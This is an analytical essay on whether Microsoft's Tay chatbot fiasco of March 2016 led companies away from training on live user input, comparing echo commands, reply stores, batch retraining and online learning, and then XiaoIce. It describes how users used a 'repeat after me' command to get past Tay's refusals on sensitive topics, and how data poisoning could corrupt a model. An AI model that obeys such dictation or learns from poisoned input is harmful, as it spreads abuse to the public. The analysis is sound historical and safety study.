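# Did Tay and the 2016 chatbot failures turn the AI industry against training on live user input?

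## Ways a chatbot can learn from its users, and what would count as influence

Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds conversations in text. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Most later chatbots do not learn from people as they talk, and writers on artificial intelligence often cite Tay as the reason. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, meaning that a company trains a model, stops changing it, tests it, and then lets the public use it. Writers disagree about how much Tay had to do with this, and they give three answers.

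One possible explanation is that companies saw what happened to Tay and gave up live learning, the obvious remedy if learning from the public was at fault. Press coverage at the time fits this explanation. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning" and quoted Microsoft's statement that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Microsoft had also advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

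Another answer is that companies avoided live learning for separate engineering, legal and commercial reasons, and that Tay became the story people told to explain the choice. Smerity's *TayAndYou*, written soon after the event, gives this view some support. It argued that many of the bot's worst posts were near copies of older text, and that Tay may have done no live learning at all. If so, the standard example used to warn against live learning is a bot that never did any. Tay could still have influenced the industry, because a company that believed live learning had ruined Tay could have acted on that belief even if it was wrong.

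The last answer is that companies never stopped training on what users type, and only filtered it and delayed its use. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, examines the privacy policies of six developers to find out how they use chats for training. Stanford University (2025) reported the paper's finding that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models, some with a way to opt out and some without. It also reported that Anthropic had just begun to train on conversations with its chatbot Claude unless the customer objected. On this view, Tay changed at most how long companies wait before training on a message and what they do with it in the meantime.

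The three answers are partly talking past one another, because "learning from users" covers several quite different mechanisms.

### Training, use and context

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds. During training, a program feeds the model example text, measures how badly the model predicted it (the *loss*), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The model responds to users by running the function with its current weights. If nothing changes the weights while the public uses the product, the model has *frozen weights*.

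A chatbot with frozen weights can still respond to what its user tells it, because its replies also depend on its *context*, the text it is given when it answers, including the conversation so far. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) told an early neural chatbot from Google that their name was David, then asked it for their name, and it replied "david". When they repeated the test with John, using the same weights, it replied "john".

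Many older chatbots had no trained weights of this kind and worked from stored text, but their makers still described them as learning. A week after Tay's withdrawal, MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected that "learning" hardly fitted a process of "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". The objection is fair, but the loose usage appears throughout the sources, so it helps to ask what physically happens to a message.

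### Five routes for one hostile message

Suppose a user types a sentence that abuses some group of people, hoping to get the chatbot to repeat it.

The shortest route from a user's words to a chatbot's output is a direct echo, in which the program copies the words into its reply, perhaps with small changes. ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, did this by swapping pronouns, so that "my boyfriend" came back as "your boyfriend". If a user types abuse, the program can repeat it immediately. In a private chat only that user sees it, but on a public account every follower may. An echo involves no learning and leaves nothing in the system, so the operator can easily undo it by deleting the post and switching off the copying. It can still embarrass a company badly. Ingram recalls that Coca-Cola launched a bot in 2015 to repost messages from fans, and that the media company Gawker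 got it to post passages of *Mein Kampf*.

In the next route, the program adds the sentence to a store of past replies. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the makers of the chatbot Cleverbot, explains the method with a version that starts out empty. A user types "hello". The program saves the line and, having no other, replies "hello". The user types "how are you?", and the program saves that as something a person may type after a greeting. Once it has hundreds of millions of lines, the program compares the whole current conversation with past ones, finds the closest match and replies with what a human typed at that point. An abusive sentence can therefore reach strangers as soon as it is in the store and somebody's conversation resembles the one in which it first appeared. The operator can undo the damage by deleting the line, but finding every such line is harder.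 Existor relied largely on hand-made lists of forbidden strings, and conceded that the lists were more complete in English than in most other languages.

The sentence may instead stay in the context, or in a saved memory that the program adds to the context in later conversations. A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that Richard Wallace began in 1995, already kept facts such as a name separately for each user. Today's chatbots that recall a user's name do something similar on a larger scale. The abuse can affect the very next reply, but normally only the user who typed it will notice, and starting a new conversation or deleting the saved entry removes it. If the operator lets many users' conversations draw on one shared memory, however, the sentence can reach strangers much as it does from a reply store.

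Batch retraining is the first route by which the message can alter the weights. The company collects conversations for a period, selects from them, trains a new version of the model and releases it after tests. If the abusive sentence gets through the selection, it has no effect until the release, usually weeks or months later, when it may affect everyone who uses the new version. The company can then restore the previous version, remove the sentence from the data and retrain. Users can also try to corrupt the next version by planting harmful or false examples, which researchers call *data poisoning*. They have to get past the filter and wait to find out whether they succeeded.

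*Online learning* removes the wait. The system updates the weights continually, from each new input or small group of inputs, while people are using it. In its simplest form the rule is:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on the latest input

For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, which makes the latest input slightly more probable next time, whether or not it was decent or true.

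A toy model with a single weight shows how quickly this can go wrong. The weight sets the probability *p* that the model gives an insult instead of a polite reply, which starts at 1 per cent. *p* is the logistic function of the weight, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the reply in the training example. For each example that contains the insult, the gradient is *p* − 1. With a step size of 0.5, one such example raises the probability to 1.6 per cent, and ten in a row raise it to about 44 per cent. If the same ten examples are instead in a batch with 9,990 polite ones, the average gradient is *p* minus the share of insults in the batch, or 0.01 − 0.001. This is positive, so the update slightly lowers the probability of an insult. Filtering out the ten insults first lowers it a little further.

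Real models have billions of weights and take far smaller steps, and messages from polite users would push an online learner back the other way. Over a long and mixed stream, the two methods can produce much the same result. They differ in the short run, when a coordinated group can supply most of an online learner's recent input. Online learning also means that nobody has looked at the data or tested the updated model before the public uses it.

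With online learning, a change to the model reaches everyone who shares it, possibly within seconds. It is also awkward to undo. An operator who has kept a copy of earlier weights can restore it, but loses everything the model has learned since. Removing only the bad lesson would require editing the weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says "we don't know how to do this reliably".

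Users can influence a model's weights without supplying any text for it to imitate, because a company can also train on *feedback signals*: ratings, corrections, or whether somebody accepted a suggestion. A hostile crowd could therefore reward bad answers as well as type them. The difference between batch and online training is also partly a matter of speed. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on the responses of live users and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Because Cursor gathers a large batch each time and tests the new weights before release, this is batch retraining in the sense used here, despite the name "real-time". The term "continual learning" is even less helpful, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies it to weights that change during use,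 while other writers include any learning after release, in batches or not.

### Practice before March 2016

The industry could have turned against training on live user input only if it was already doing it, or at least planning to. Chatbots that reused their users' words were common well before Tay, and some were very popular. Rollo Carpenter put Jabberwacky online in 1996 and renamed it Cleverbot in 2006. That year he won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like program, with a bot that, according to MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006), learned by analysing its online conversations. By January 2016 Cleverbot was taking in 4 to 7 million exchanges a day. Much of its material came straight from the public. For example, Existor gave the program full support for the Greek alphabet only in late 2014, and a year later the active store held nearly 40,000 rows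 of Greek, almost all from users.

SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot dating from 2002, works in a similar way. Its description in Apple's app store says that it has been learning pairs of questions and answers from many people and using them in chats. In early 2012, four years before Tay, Thailand's culture ministry complained because users had taught it Thai swear words. According to PRI (2012), the developer agreed to take a list of the words and erase them. After erasing them, the developer kept collecting replies from users. It was still doing so a year after Tay, when campaigners against bullying raised the alarm about the app in Britain and Ireland. International Business Times UK's *What is SimSimi?* explains the worry that one child could attach a cruel reply to a name, and the next person to type that name would see it.

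These companies knew about hostile users and used filters to deal with them. Existor's rules largely banned swearing and explicit sexual references from the set of lines Cleverbot could use in replies. In January 2016 that set held about 279 million exchanges out of some 1.4 billion the company had kept, although limits on storage and processing explain part of the difference.

Wallace drew a stricter conclusion. In a July 2002 Slashdot interview, *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 3*, he estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of A.L.I.C.E.'s users were abusive. *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, published in 2009, describes his response. The software logged inputs for which it had no specific answer and proposed new patterns to match them. A human editor, the "botmaster", then wrote a reply, or skipped or deleted the proposal. Wallace considered automating the editor's job but advised against it, since "many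 clients try to deliberately sabotage the bot with false information". He added that even a child should not be sent out to learn language "on the street" without supervision. Later writers drew nearly the same lesson from Tay, which was released seven years after Wallace published this advice.

Neural chatbots, from which today's products descend, started with fixed data. Vinyals and Le trained one model on 30 million tokens of chats from an IT helpdesk (a token is a word or a piece of one) and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. They trained each until it stopped improving, then scored it on conversations they had held back. The helpdesk model reached a perplexity of 8, against 18 for an older statistical method. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Such a score applies only to the weights that were tested,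 and it would soon have been out of date if the model had kept changing with each conversation. Research practice therefore favoured fixed weights for reasons unrelated to trolls.

By January 2016, two months before Tay, Existor had begun to combine the two traditions by training a neural model on 7.5 million rows of logged Cleverbot conversations. This fits the last of the three answers, in which a company collects what users type and trains on it later.

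The claim that Tay turned the industry against training on live user input is therefore harder to establish than it looks. Live reuse of users' text was widespread in 2016, but mostly through reply stores. Tay could have turned companies against online learning only if some company was updating a chatbot's weights live, or planned to, and then dropped the idea. Tay may still have had a more modest influence by keeping companies from trying it later when they otherwise might have.

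### Judging influence

The grade of the evidence matters most. *Contemporary evidence* is a document from the time of a decision that states the reason for it, such as a design paper, a policy or a company announcement. *Retrospective evidence* is a later account by someone who took part in the decision. It can reveal motives that nobody wrote down at the time, but the participant has since heard the Tay story many times and may misremember it as the reason. A *retelling* comes from someone who took no part in the decision and cites no participant or document. Even a large number of retellings shows only that the story was popular.

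If a company was already training on fixed data before Tay launched on 23 March 2016, Tay cannot be why it started, though Tay may be one reason it carried on. Wallace's human editor and Google's fixed datasets both predate the launch.

The practice a document connects with Tay also matters, because people drew different lessons from the episode. Even in the first days, stopping live learning was not the obvious choice. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst whom Ingram quotes, suggested a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days. Smerity wanted filters on the bot's output and on its training data. MIT Technology Review complained that Tay could not tell when people were toying with it. A company could have followed any of this advice, and so been influenced by Tay, while its chatbot went on learning from users. A later document that mentions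 Tay in support of content filters or testing by hostile users is therefore evidence of influence on those practices, and should not count as evidence that Tay turned the industry against learning from users.

The last test is whether another cause would have been enough. If the cost of testing a model that keeps changing, or the law on personal data, would have led a company to freeze its weights anyway, then Tay was at most an extra reason. This is the least certain of the tests, because nobody can rerun the decade without Tay and decisions often have several sufficient causes. Companies also rarely publish the designs they rejected, so the lack of a document naming Tay is only weak evidence against its influence. Strong evidence for its influence would be something like an internal memo from the spring of 2016 in which a company ordered an end to live updates of its chatbot's weights and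 gave Tay as the reason.

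## Tay in March 2016: what happened and what the bot learned

Even a memo of that kind would record only what a company believed about Tay. It is harder to find out what Tay did with its users' words, because Microsoft disclosed little about the bot's design before the launch and not much more after the failure. The public evidence is mainly a few sentences of advertising, some press statements, an apology, a later interview with a senior manager, and the tweets that outsiders saved before Microsoft deleted them.

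### From launch to the accidental return

Microsoft launched Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Its research division and Bing search team had built the bot to talk like a 19-year-old American and to amuse people aged 18 to 24. A BuzzFeed News reporter who tried Tay for a week before the launch found it entertaining but sometimes nonsensical. It played games and answered every message, but in group chats it lost track of who was speaking to whom. It would also take a position on almost anything, and replied "of course" when the reporter asked whether it would kill baby Hitler.

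Hostile users found Tay within hours. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He used tweets and threads from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking public figures. The first thread about Tay began at 11 a.m. For nearly six hours, people baited the bot more or less at random, getting plenty of laughs but, in Thomas's judgment, not corrupting it. At about 4.50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would obey the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with an example.

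Tay's last tweet of the night, shortly after midnight, was "c u soon humans need sleep now". In 16 hours it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). That is about 100 a minute, too many for any staff to have read them all before they went out.

On Thursday Microsoft gave the press two different explanations. In the first, quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company said that "as it learns" Tay gave some inappropriate responses, "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". The later statement, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To “Coordinated Effort” By Users*, still called Tay a machine learning project, but it omitted "as it learns" and blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That wording fits an echo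 command better than a corrupted model, though "commenting skills" is vague enough to cover both. BuzzFeed News also asked why Tay had no block on words such as the n-word, and a spokesperson had no immediate explanation.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March in a blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent".

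Tay came back online by accident on Wednesday 30 March. According to The Independent's *TayTweets*, the account became public again in the morning, and Tay repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest". It then tweeted that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police, and Microsoft made the account private after a few more foul-mouthed tweets. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay posted several tweets a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, and seemed to be talking to itself as well as to other accounts. A bot that answers every message would get stuck in a loop like this if it treated its own tweets as messages, but Microsoft did not confirm that this was the fault.

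The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016) reported Microsoft's explanation that staff had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* mentioned the possibility that someone had hacked the account. The company's version is simpler, and it means that Microsoft was still testing Tay and making what it called "adjustments" a week after the launch, so it had not yet decided to scrap the bot.

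### What Microsoft promised

Critics most often held one sentence against Microsoft: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Many reports stopped there, but on Tay's website, which Snopes quoted at length, the sentence continued "so the experience can be more personalized for you". The first half alone suggests a bot that improves for everybody as the public talks to it. A bot that becomes more personal may only be storing information about each user, as A.L.I.C.E. had done since the 1990s.

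Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led Tay's development, made much the same promise to BuzzFeed News. London said Tay would get smarter in how it could "speak to you in a way that's more appropriate and more relevant". When the reporter asked how this worked, London would only call it "part of the special sauce".

Microsoft's description of its data handling also suggests that Tay kept notes on individual users. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay would keep track of a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status if the user shared them, and might turn them into a simple profile that the user could delete. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people.

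Microsoft also reserved the right to keep anonymised data and conversations for up to a year. Anonymised conversations are of little use for personalisation because they can't be matched to a person, so the company presumably wanted them for research or a later version. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that Microsoft would develop the experience "based on what they are seeing as people chat with her more". This sounds like staff studying logs and then changing the product, a slow and supervised way of learning from users, though it does not rule out a faster method running alongside.

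The only sources Microsoft named for Tay's initial material were "relevant public data", which it said it had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, and text by a staff that included improvisational comedians. It did not identify the public data, so nobody outside the company could check whether a particular phrase was in Tay before the public started using it.

The best early reason to suspect that Tay reused users' words live was a comparison with XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Chinese chatbot. The Daily Herald's launch-day article, *Meet Tay, the creepy-realistic robot who talks just like a teen*, reported that XiaoIce added each new conversation to the database it drew on, and suggested that readers could "perhaps infer a little" about Tay from this. If Tay had the same design and added conversations at once, it could have repeated a troll's line to a stranger the same afternoon. But the article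 presented this as a guess, and Microsoft could easily have changed the design for a new bot in another language.

Ftrain asked Tay what database it used, and Tay answered, "Talking with humans is my only way to learn". This is a chatbot's output rather than an engineer's account, so it is weak evidence of how Tay learned. When Ftrain asked whether the database was SQL Server, Tay replied, "it is pretty addicting?"

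### How the offensive posts came about

The best-documented way users got Tay to post offensive text was by having it repeat their words. Davi Ottenheimer, who noticed this early, described the steps in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). A user typed "repeat after me", and Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then typed something offensive, and Tay posted the same words. A screenshot of the last step alone could make it look as if Tay had generated the words itself.

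The "repeat after me" command also bypassed Tay's defences. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows an exchange in which a user tried to provoke an anti-Semitic remark and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The same user then succeeded with "repeat after me". Tay had prepared answers for several sensitive subjects. Thomas found one for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the world of video games, and New America mentions one for the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Microsoft seems to have applied these precautions to Tay's ordinary replies but overlooked text that users dictated.

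It is unclear why anyone built the command. BuzzFeed News called it a game. Ingram, in Fortune (2016), compared it with SmarterChild, a chatbot of the early 2000s that repeated what users said to keep them talking. Thomas guessed that developers had used it for testing and failed to remove it, and on 26 March proposed a source for it in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). Public copies of A.L.I.C.E.'s rules contain entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", so Microsoft may have borrowed the rules and left these entries in.

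The match is weaker than the title of the post suggests. "Repeat after me" does not produce an echo in either of the two versions Thomas examined. One replies with three dots, and the other proposes a conversation instead of word games. Only "repeat this" makes the program copy the user's text. A programmer could also write an echo command in a few lines without borrowing it. Thomas called the link to A.L.I.C.E. an inference, but Ottenheimer, who cited the analysis within days, called it "scientific proof".

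Other posts repeated text from before Tay's launch. Stephen Merity, who writes as Smerity, gave the example of a seemingly witty reply that used the same words as a tweet from a month earlier. Merity suspected that Tay ran on a recurrent neural network, which generates a reply one word at a time, like the Google chatbot that Vinyals and Le had described. Such a network can *overfit*, memorising stretches of its training data instead of learning general patterns, and then reproduce them.

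A program that searches a store of old conversations for a suitable reply would produce the same copies without a neural network. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft, wrote that "Tay is a search engine" and had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. The comment fits the copied replies, but anyone could have written it.

Whichever mechanism Tay used, text from February suggests that the problem was in its data before the launch. This is not proof, because a user could have fed the bot an old joke on the day. Smerity also published only one matched pair and no count, so finding out how many of the worst posts were copies would take a much larger comparison.

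Users could also get offensive posts out of Tay by sending it pictures. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and post a message over it. BuzzFeed News shows it doing this first with Donald Trump and then with Hitler. Fast Company recalls that Tay captioned a selfie of Lili Cheng, the director of the Microsoft lab that developed it, as the "cougar in the room". According to Smerity, Tay had only a small number of phrases for captions, so people could try pictures until a bad pairing came up. This did not require Tay to learn anything, and a list of forbidden words would not have helped much, since even a harmless compliment is offensive on a photograph of Hitler.

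The posts that nobody dictated matter most for the argument about learning. In the most famous one, a user who had been having an unremarkable chat with Tay asked whether the British comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", it replied "It was made up", followed by a clapping-hands emoji.

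The Verge found that Tay's tweets contradicted each other. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and also posted "i love feminism now". It called Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, a hero in one tweet and insulted her in another, and no user had asked it to repeat either sentence. One would expect such contradictions from a program that stitches replies together from the tweets of many people who disagree. If users were successfully retraining Tay, its tweets should have become more abusive as the day went on. The obvious way to check is to count, hour by hour, the abusive posts that users had not dictated, but none of the published analyses includes such a count.

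### The dispute over learning

Thomas's blog post is unusually useful because it records how Thomas's view changed. In the first version, Thomas argued that "repeat after me" did lasting damage. Tay supposedly added the dictated text to its language system and could reuse it in later replies, and because the bot learned continuously, each further conversation with the trolls reinforced it. This would have been online learning in the full sense, or at least a constantly growing store of replies.

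In an update at 5.25 p.m. the same day, Thomas withdrew the claim, writing "I now think that the previous paragraph is wrong". A search had found no case in which Tay reused the dictated text. As far as Thomas could tell, Tay repeated the words once, and the users then spread them through retweets and screenshots.

Later that evening Thomas found the Gervais exchange in Google's cached copy of Twitter, with no "repeat after me" before it. Thomas acknowledged that this was a real exception but did not conclude that trolls had taught Tay the answer. Programs that generate sentences from a large body of text often combine associated ideas nonsensically. Thomas suggested that if the question had been whether Gervais was a Christian, the same sentence pattern might have produced the answer that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity, and readers would have found this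 merely odd.

Thomas did accept that persistent trolling can corrupt a chatbot, and quoted a developer whose bot turned "casually racist" within a day or two of its release. The developer used the logs to trace this to one particularly vitriolic person, whose dislike of Asians the bot had picked up. The developer left the bot running, and over several months of other conversation it became much less racist, though it never quite stopped. Nobody outside Microsoft has been able to trace Tay's language to the people who taught it in this way.

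Ottenheimer was more categorical, concluding that "The bot wasn't being taught". According to flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. This is strong evidence that echoes made up most of the scandal, but it does not fully support the conclusion. "Almost always" allows for exceptions, and the tweets Ottenheimer published as proof were, by the blog's own description, a small and non-random sample. Ottenheimer also claimed that The Verge agreed. The Verge did report that many of the nastiest posts were copies made on request, but it also discussed unprompted ones and thought that some of what people were telling Tay was "sinking in".

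IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion from Ottenheimer. It acknowledges the "repeat after me" attack but adds that Tay had also "internalized" some of the trolls' language and went on to use it without prompting. Its example is again the Gervais tweet, but it doesn't identify a user who had earlier told Tay something about Hitler and atheism, which it would need to do to support the claim. The tweet shows that Tay could be offensive without being told what to say, but bad data from before the launch, which Smerity had blamed in the first days, could explain it equally well.

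Several writers reached the same view as IEEE Spectrum with less argument. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, described the echo command and inferred from London's promise that Tay had also drawn on racist remarks when it answered other people. BuzzFeed News stated as fact that Tay's AI had absorbed hate speech "as part of her learning process", citing echo exchanges and the same promise. Ftrain said, without giving a source, that Tay copied bits of input into a database of stock phrases. In MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote that Microsoft had designed the system to put users' text into both its personal replies and its tweets, but he did not explain how he knew.

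Hammond and the others may have been right, but their agreement adds little evidence because so much of it is based on one advertising sentence, whose full text promised personalisation. Anyone in the industry who followed the news that week would still have believed that live learning had ruined Tay.

Thomas's chronology is a rough test of that belief. If Tay had been updating itself quickly from everything it read, nearly six hours of baiting should have had some visible effect before anyone found the echo command. Thomas saw none in the 4chan threads, and the worst posts that can be traced came after 4.50 p.m. The test is not conclusive. Trolls were a small part of Tay's traffic in the morning, and their numbers presumably grew once word got round. A bot that learned slowly, or updated overnight, would also have looked unchanged for six hours, although learning that slow could hardly explain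 Nazi posts by the evening.

Smerity's argument that Tay may have done no online learning is therefore reasonable but unproven. Old data, an echo command and a few stock captions would be enough to explain the posts that outsiders have traced. But Tay might still have been learning from users all day without that learning causing the scandal.

### What Lee and Horvitz said

Lee's apology was Microsoft's most considered statement at the time, and its language is closer to that of computer security than machine learning. Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited "a vulnerability in Tay", and that although the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, an omission Vanian (2016) pointed out the same day in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Engadget's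 *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) supplied the missing detail, reporting that attackers had exploited a weakness that made Tay repeat vile statements.

Engadget's reading is probably correct. "Repeat after me" is a specific weakness that the company could have overlooked and then removed, and the attack on it was coordinated through 4chan. Still, learning from strangers without checking what they teach could also count as a vulnerability. Lee's wording allows both readings, and the company had some reason to be vague because it faced questions about a forgotten test command.

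Lee comes closest to an admission about learning in his closing paragraph, which MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* reprinted. He wrote that "AI systems feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people," so the challenges were as much social as technical. Lee was describing AI systems in general, and he did not specify whether Tay did this by changing its weights, by storing replies, or through the staff who read its logs.

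Lee was much clearer about what should happen next. He said Microsoft would do everything possible to limit technical exploits, but could not foresee every misuse and would have to learn from its mistakes. He thought that doing AI well required developers to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", cautiously and without giving offence. He did not propose that chatbots should stop learning from users. The lesson Microsoft announced two days after the launch was to expect attacks and keep experimenting in public.

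Cheng later drew a similar lesson. Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng* quotes an interview in which she said that "the lesson of Tay isn't that bots are bad" and that developers should think harder about the people who use them. Her remarks count as retrospective evidence because her lab had built Tay, though they are second-hand. They too are about social norms and include no objection to training on conversations.

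The account that best supports the idea that Tay learned from its users came two years later, in Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018). "We didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world," Eric Horvitz, a managing director at Microsoft Research, told the magazine. After the failure, he had asked the senior staff who worked on language processing to find out what had gone wrong, and they quickly concluded that the team had overlooked basic good practice for chatbots. The article explains that simpler programs usually had blacklists of offensive words, but that there were "no safeguards to limit the type of data Tay would absorb".

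The sentence about safeguards is in the reporter's words, not a quotation from Horvitz. If Horvitz did put it that way, a senior manager with access to an internal inquiry was saying that Tay took in users' words without restriction. But the reporter had already written that Tay "would learn and mimic speech from the people she engaged with", and may have described the staff's findings with that in mind. "Absorb" could mean that Tay stored the text, trained on it, or only accepted it and repeated it on command.

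The sentence also seems to clash with Lee, who wrote in 2016 that the team "planned and implemented a lot of filtering" and had stress-tested the bot. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they refer to different filters. Microsoft said it had filtered the public data before the launch. The vulgarity filters that Microsoft sources described to BuzzFeed News, and Tay's refusals to discuss Gamergate, worked on its replies. Neither precaution would have limited what users could put in once the bot was live, which on this reading is the gap that Horvitz's staff described.

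Accepting input from anyone was dangerous whether or not Tay learned from it, because the echo command worked without any learning. So the Horvitz interview cannot settle the disagreement between Smerity and IEEE Spectrum, even though it is the best evidence from inside the company.

### What Microsoft's records could settle

Saved conversations leave no serious doubt that Tay had an echo command, and they show that Tay also produced some offensive sentences without it. Proving that Tay learned from the public would require a phrase that one user typed on 23 March, that was not already in Tay's data, and that Tay later sent to a different person who had not asked for it. An outsider with a good archive of tweets might find a phrase that one user typed and Tay later sent to another, but could not show that it was new to Tay, because Microsoft never released the starting data. The outsider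 would also lack the private conversations on Kik and GroupMe.

If Microsoft kept the right files, it could determine whether Tay learned from the public. Comparing Tay's weights from the morning and night of 23 March would show whether there had been any online learning, since without it they would be identical. If Tay chose its replies from a store, the dates of the entries would show whether the store grew that day. If the store grew while the weights stayed fixed, Tay was similar to Cleverbot but had much worse filters. If neither changed, Tay learned nothing from the public beyond what it may have noted about individual users, even though it became the standard example of a bot that learns from strangers.

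Hammond asked for something like this on 30 March 2016, hoping that Tay would return and explain "the source of each and every one of its tweets". The staff Horvitz assigned to the case presumably looked at some of these records. The Fortune interview contains two sentences about what they found.

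## Microsoft after Tay: XiaoIce, Zo, Bing Chat and company rules

After Tay failed in 2016, Microsoft continued to collect users' conversations and build chatbots from them, even though it had more reason to stop than any other company. Tay had embarrassed it, and only Microsoft could examine Tay's records. It did restrict what its bots would discuss, release them more gradually and set up bodies to review its work on AI.

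### XiaoIce

XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot that reporters compared with Tay, ran both before and after Tay's launch, so its history should show whether Microsoft changed its practice. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) is an insider account of the system, since all four authors worked for Microsoft. The company released XiaoIce in May 2014, and the bot had more than 660 million users by the time of the paper.

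XiaoIce took most of its replies from a database of remarks paired with responses. Some pairs came from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch, Microsoft also began collecting pairs from XiaoIce's own conversations with users, and by May 2018 it had more than 30 billion of these. According to Zhou and colleagues, 70 per cent of XiaoIce's replies by then came from its own past conversations.

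The count of conversation pairs covers four years, 22 months before Tay's launch and 26 months after it. It has no separate figure for 2016, so it can't show whether Tay affected the collection. If Microsoft collected pairs at a steady rate, more than half of them date from after the scandal. Microsoft would have stopped collecting conversations if it had thought reusing them was too dangerous.

Microsoft filtered what it collected. The software labelled each pair with details such as the topic, the speakers' mood and, where it knew the user, a profile. It kept only pairs whose response suited XiaoIce's character, an 18-year-old girl who is "reliable, sympathetic, affectionate", and it removed personal details, inappropriate content and spelling mistakes. When a user wrote something new, the program first filled in what the message left unsaid, such as by replacing "him" with the name of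 the singer being discussed. It then retrieved up to 400 possible replies from the database and ranked them.

This is stricter than Cleverbot's lists of forbidden strings, because a line had to fit a character as well as avoid bad words. A cruel remark in polite language might pass a word list but fail XiaoIce's test. The paper says the filter was needed especially for text from the internet. This suggests that its authors worried less about what users typed to the bot, which is odd given what happened with Tay.

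XiaoIce is hard to compare with Tay because their account of the database has two gaps. They do not state whether a conversation took minutes or months to enter the database. They also leave unclear whether a stored response could be something a user had typed, or only something XiaoIce had said. If Microsoft stored only the bot's side, a troll could have influenced which old line XiaoIce repeated but would have had no easy way to add a new one.

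Microsoft also trained a neural network in XiaoIce on the same pairs, so users' conversations affected its weights. The network wrote up to 20 candidate replies, mainly to cover subjects for which the database had no good match. The paper defines the training goal as making the responses in a given set of pairs as probable as possible on average. This goal is consistent with batch retraining and doesn't require the weights to change during a conversation.

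Microsoft used feedback signals too. It tuned XiaoIce to keep people talking and measured success by the average number of turns per conversation, which reached 23. The program ranked possible new topics partly by how often users had accepted them before. Staff tested new components on live users and kept the ones that did well. During a test of the component that estimates a user's mood and interests, XiaoIce's active users on the Chinese social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Microsoft released the component in July 2018.

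XiaoIce therefore rules out the simplest version of the Tay story, in which Microsoft learned in March 2016 that it must not build chatbots from users' conversations. Microsoft may still have applied that lesson to new products while leaving XiaoIce alone because it was already a success. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot is a better test of that possibility.

### Zo

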